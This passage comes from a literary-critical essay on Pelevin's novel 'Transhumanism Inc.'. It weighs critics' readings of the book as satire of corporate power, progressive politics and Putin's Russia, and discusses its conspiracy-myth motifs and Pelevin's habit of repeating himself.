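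She extends the argument to the rich, and regards their paradise in the jars as another form of captivity. This is her best point, given how completely the machines control what a client perceives. She is less convincing when she says that people in the novel feel chronic sadness and an unconscious longing for their lost identity. She quotes no character who feels this, and Manya seems quite content. Sadness across the whole population would also suggest that the implants were not working.

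Liu and Wang argue that power and money have captured technology. They support this claim well with passages about the corporation's monopoly on advanced AI, the "chipped brains" of ordinary people and the elite's vault in Nevada. They then draw on the economist and political philosopher Friedrich Hayek, who distinguished two kinds of rationalism. Evolutionary rationalists think that societies develop by trial and error without anyone designing them, so reform should be gradual. Constructivist rationalists think that people can design a society by reason. Hayek considered this arrogant because he thought reason grows out of rules that nobody invented.

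Liu and Wang admit that Pelevin, as a novelist, is not directly arguing for either side, but they conclude that he sees the rational world as a giant prison in which everyone is an inmate. The comparison with Hayek fits the implant, because someone has decided in advance what people will want. It fits the company less well, since Hayek defended markets and TRANSHUMANISM INC. sells a service. Liu and Wang themselves find sharp criticism of capitalism in the novel. A follower of Hayek could reply that a company with a legal monopoly is not a free market, but then the problem is the monopoly and not reason. The evidence that Pelevin sees the rational world as a prison is also thin. Shortly before making the claim, Liu and Wang quote a joke about stepping into the same river twice, according to which anyone can manage to grow old and die on the bank.

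They also believe that Pelevin longs for a return to nature. Pańkowska's view is more plausible. She thinks Pelevin is as sceptical about this retreat as about technical progress, because in the novel bondage comes back along with the carts.

Skoropanova puts less emphasis on the machines. She calls the world of the series a "retro-future" because technology has changed while greed, violence and the division of society into top and bottom have not. She finds a similar pattern in other Russian fiction about immortality. In Dmitry Glukhovsky's "The Future", a united Europe has vaccinated everyone against death and treats unauthorised pregnancy as a crime. Immortality there is part of a basic social package, whereas Pelevin's characters have to buy it, but neither society has become kinder.

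Skoropanova's best evidence is what the rich do in their simulations. They could be anything, yet they choose to make gold by alchemy or play a despotic emperor. These examples come from the sequels, though Bro Kukurator's private Eden in the first book isn't very imaginative either. She concludes that Pelevin does not reject transhumanism and wants individuals to improve morally, because society cannot change otherwise. She bases this on "A Sinistra", in which Marcus Sorgenfrei repents. Pelevin published that novel four years later, so it is weak evidence of his aims in 2021.

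### Feminism, identity politics and green politics

The novel could also be read as a satire mainly of progressives rather than of digital platforms. It has a victorious matriarchy, a calendar that counts the years of Green Power, and a forbidden word whose abbreviation copies "n-word". In a 2021 review, Sabourin describes the novel's focus as a "Zuckerberg-Goldenstern" capitalism of information networks, and calls this capitalism eco-fundamentalist and feminist-fundamentalist.

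Pelevin had already ridiculed feminism and the #MeToo campaign against sexual abuse in "Secret Views of Mount Fuji" (2018), a novel about oligarchs who buy Buddhist enlightenment. In one scene an oligarch has sex with a maid wearing a #MeToo T-shirt. E. Pisareva's review for Afisha Daily was titled "Generation #MeToo: Viktor Pelevin against feminism". E. Kuznetsova argued on the news site Fontanka.ru that he was laughing at a particular movement and its extremes, not at women in general.

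In her chapter on the novel, *W poszukiwaniu utraconego (czy nieosiągalnego?) szczęścia*, Pańkowska takes a middle position. She allows that the jokes may be a provocation meant to warn against radicalism, and points out that the men in the book are just as greedy and dishonest as the women. She still finds the T-shirt scene distasteful and thinks the outrage is understandable. Pelevin returned to the subject in "Krut", where feminism clashes with traditionalism, according to Qalam's *Viktor Pelevin’s ‘Stop-Word’*. The matriarchy in the 2021 novel is therefore unlikely to be mere decoration.

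Liu and Wang offer a way to connect this satire to the attack on corporate power. They treat identity politics as a product of the capitalist order and say the novel makes readers ask who profits from conflicts between generations, sexes and races. In the Good State, the people underground profit, since women have power mainly above ground and the outrage over the GSh-word protects the corporation's public face. So when Pelevin mocks progressive manners in these scenes, he also mocks the people who benefit from them.

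A reader could agree that corporations use progressive language for their own ends and still find the satire unfair, because the novel treats a victory for women as one of the signs that things have gone wrong.

### Is the target Putin's Russia?

Sabourin argues that Russian dystopias since Vladimir Sorokin's "Blue Lard" (1999) have mixed the future with the distant past to describe the present. He reads Pelevin's series this way, as a history of the Putin era. The Good State suits this reading because it has a ruling party of compassionate Bolsheviks and has revived serfdom.

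Most of Sabourin's detailed evidence, however, comes from the third book, "Journey to Eleusis". In it Porfiry, the police algorithm from "iPhuck 10", has become emperor of a simulation called ROMA-3. The name alludes to the "Third Rome", the old doctrine that Moscow is heir to the Roman and Byzantine empires. Porfiry governs mainly by generating verbal messages, which make up ninety per cent of his work. Near the end he finishes off a gladiator with an axe while singing, in Greek, that everything is going according to plan. Sabourin recognises the Kremlin's phrase about the war in Ukraine, and sees in the former policeman another man with a background in the security services.

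This is persuasive for a 2023 novel, but Sabourin names network capitalism as the main subject of the 2021 book, so he offers little support for the view that the earlier book is chiefly about Putin. Hindsight can also distort readings of the 2021 novel. Pańkowska writes that Bro Kukurator's unique national weapon sounds ominously familiar in view of Russian nuclear blackmail. Pelevin may well have had Russian missiles in mind, since Putin was boasting about new ones in 2018, but the novel appeared six months before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

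The forbidden words in the series show how much the invasion changed. In "KGBT+", characters avoid the word "war" and say "the V-word", after the Russian *voina*. By then the Russian authorities were prosecuting people for calling the invasion of Ukraine a war. One passage claims that the N-word is punished more strictly in the West than the V-word is in Moscow. Sabourin objects that this equates cancelled careers with long prison sentences, and he compares the idea to an engine running idle. The GSh-word is older than the wartime ban, so it cannot be a comment on it. Pelevin had already worked out a comic model of censorship, partly from an English euphemism, and he then applied it to something much worse, although the model has no good way to distinguish losing points from going to jail.

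Elkan observes that Pelevin mocks the Western countries of the series as sharply as he does the Good State. Reading the novel as a critique of Russia explains the party and the generals, but not why the head of state is a customer of a company with its vaults in Nevada. Pelevin has put Russia inside a larger system that he also dislikes, where Russia's rulers are ordinary clients.

### Manya wakes up

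The first story creates a more serious difficulty. In Gallerix's account, when Manya falls down the mine, she turns out to be Goldenstern, who has also been playing her relatives and the minstrels. The world is therefore a theatre with one actor in every role, not the shooting range her aunt called it, although Manya still ends up as a target.

If ruler and ruled are the same mind, the story seems to have no victim. The implant deceived only the man who wanted to be deceived, and he had arranged the girl with the falling social index as his own entertainment. This metaphysical reading has plenty of other support. In his subtitle, Tsymbalyuk calls Goldenstern's name the name of God, and "Aton" is the Russian form of Aten, the sun disc that the pharaoh Akhenaten worshipped. Liu and Wang call Goldenstern the chief fetish of samsara, the Buddhist cycle of death and rebirth, because he has hidden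 the truth behind the illusory world of the jars.

Elkan says the main theme of practically every Pelevin novel is that what people take for reality is an illusion. She quotes another critic, Veprev, who says Pelevin's earlier heroes usually aim to save themselves by understanding how the world works and ceasing to count themselves part of it. Somebody who succeeds in this has no reason to reform the social index, because he only has to stop believing in it.

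The political criticism still holds because Goldenstern's game imitates a life that people outside the simulation really lead, and the other stories follow some of those people. Gallerix also presents the awakening as the twist of one story and does not say that everybody in the novel is Goldenstern.

The other reason is that Goldenstern can wake up. He experiences ignorance, dependence and violent death as a luxury holiday, then returns to being the most celebrated person on Earth. A real girl in Manya's position would die in the mine. Other rich clients rent living people's bodies, and Goldenstern goes further by consuming a whole life. On this reading, the twist makes the inequality worse, because the rich can buy even the experience of being oppressed.

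Magun (2017), in *Viktor Pelevin's Postmodern Apocalypse*, found a similar mixture in the earlier novels. In many of them, a world that the reader has accepted turns out to be the deliberate work of a demiurge, a lesser creator god, whom Pelevin portrays realistically as a spin doctor. The reader therefore has to ask both who made the world and who paid him to make it. Goldenstern fits this type because he is both an object of worship and the face of a brand.

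The final pages are harder to reconcile with a political reading. In them, Goldenstern turns round "in the stream of causes and effects" and goes down again to human meanings. This language suits a cosmic mind better than a rich man in a jar. If he is meant to be the consciousness behind everyone, the corporation is an illusion no more important than any other. The passage leaves unclear which he is. Liu and Wang don't resolve this either. They write that all attempts to escape the prison are futile but, a little later, that the inner light of the soul can free people from it.

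The description of control remains accurate under either interpretation. What the metaphysical reading removes is any reason to think that political action would help.

### The "Lament" and the hidden owners

Pelevin's plot also resembles an antisemitic conspiracy myth, in which a secret group owns the world and rules through puppets. The minstrels' "Lament of Goldenstern" is openly such a myth, and its villain has a Jewish-sounding surname. The name comes from "Hamlet", where Russian translators usually write it "Gildenstern". Pelevin changed both halves to make "Goldenshtern", and he must have expected Russian readers to notice that it now ends in the German and Yiddish word for "star", as many Ashkenazi surnames do.

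Liu and Wang say the novel gives particular attention to Jews and Roma, and they list xenophobia and white supremacy among its subjects. They think Pelevin is examining where conspiracy thinking really comes from. Łaniewski (2019), in *Spisek i absurd* ("Conspiracy and Absurdity"), calls the figure of the Jew one of the most common literary concepts in Russian postmodernism.

There is a good case that Pelevin is mocking the myth. The "Lament" is a parody, sung for money to people who gain points by objecting, and if the generals are right about the real owner, it has the wrong villain. The first story ends with another joke, in which Goldenstern has put on, for himself, a song about his own limitless power.

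But much of the plot confirms the myth. The rulers are in jars, the public does not know who owns the corporation, and the man the generals name is Rosencrantz, whose surname a hostile listener would also take for Jewish. Conspiracy theorists are used to learning that the supposed mastermind was a front for someone better hidden. Behind all these men are the vampires, who live on human energy, and antisemitic propaganda has long portrayed Jews as bloodsuckers.

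The history of Pelevin's vampires counts against an ethnic reading. Sabourin traces them to the mosquitoes of "The Life of Insects" (1993), which represented the businessmen of the Yeltsin years. In "Empire V" the vampires admire Russia's oil wells, which suck black liquid from the planet, and in "Batman Apollo" their emperor has an American superhero's name. Through the vampires, Pelevin satirizes Russian capital, the Russian state and American power. Sabourin describes humans at the end of "Transhumanism Inc." as the vampires' dairy cattle, so every human is a victim, whatever their origin.

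Pelevin therefore ridicules the antisemitic version of the story but keeps its structure. Readers who already believe in hidden masters will find little in the plot to discourage them, and they can quote the surnames. Gallerix calls the song antisemitic, not the novel, which seems right, though Pelevin took a risk he could have avoided by choosing different names. Scholars are still writing about the subject. A 2026 University of Toronto Press collection includes chapters by Livers on "post-paranoia", Steiner on this novel and Wakamiya on reception.

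### Has Pelevin written this book before?

Bloodsucking elites and false worlds appear in so many Pelevin novels that critics have long accused him of repeating himself. Elkan cites the literary scholar S. A. Kibalnik, who wrote in 2006 that Pelevin's endless copying of himself was beginning to worry his admirers. Pańkowska finds this criticism hard to dispute, but suggests that repetition may be part of his method. The narrator of "iPhuck 10" says that some writers spend their lives writing one book, that others spend theirs writing none, and that the second kind review the first. Elkan takes this as Pelevin's own answer to his critics, but the speaker appears to be the novel-writing algorithm Porfiry, so the defence may be part of the joke.

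The complaint matters for the political reading. According to a reviewer of Sofya Khagi's *Pelevin and Unfreedom* (2021), the central theme of Pelevin's work is the consumer society that traps every human being. If he has been writing about this since the 1990s, the implants might only be a new way to present an old idea. In "Empire V", vampires already controlled people without electronics. Some of the literary games are old too. Sabourin points out that one of the seven stories in "Transhumanism Inc." takes its title, "Mitya's Love", from Ivan Bunin, whose style Pelevin had imitated in the early story "Nika" (1992).

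The trap works differently in the 2021 novel, though. The earlier vampires relied on greed in general, whereas the implant works on one person and one product at a time. Although Sabourin says he has asked every autumn whether to give up on Pelevin, he also admires the book's execution. He finds a "sober horror" in its stories that "KGBT+" dilutes into a parody of self-help literature.

Elkan defends Pelevin differently. She agrees that his late novels have less of the old irony and complexity, but thinks readers have mistaken a change for a decline. She sees him as moving from postmodernism, which takes grand beliefs apart, to metamodernism, which allows sincerity and faith again while keeping some irony. As evidence, she sorts words for "good" and "love" in "A Sinistra" into neutral, ironic and sincere uses. She says neutral uses are the most common but gives no totals. She classes the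 name "Good State" as ironic, so her argument does little to defend the 2021 novel against the charge of repetition.

The sincere uses concern a faith called Volnobeg, which resembles Christianity and offers Sorgenfrei a hope of salvation. Elkan explains that it is a "contextual religion". The corporation's neural network designs such religions for each client from a personal profile, the way an advertising system selects advertisements. She could reply that metamodernist writers deliberately blur the line between irony and belief. Even so, the most sincere feeling in the series comes from a product that TRANSHUMANISM INC. has tailored to the customer.
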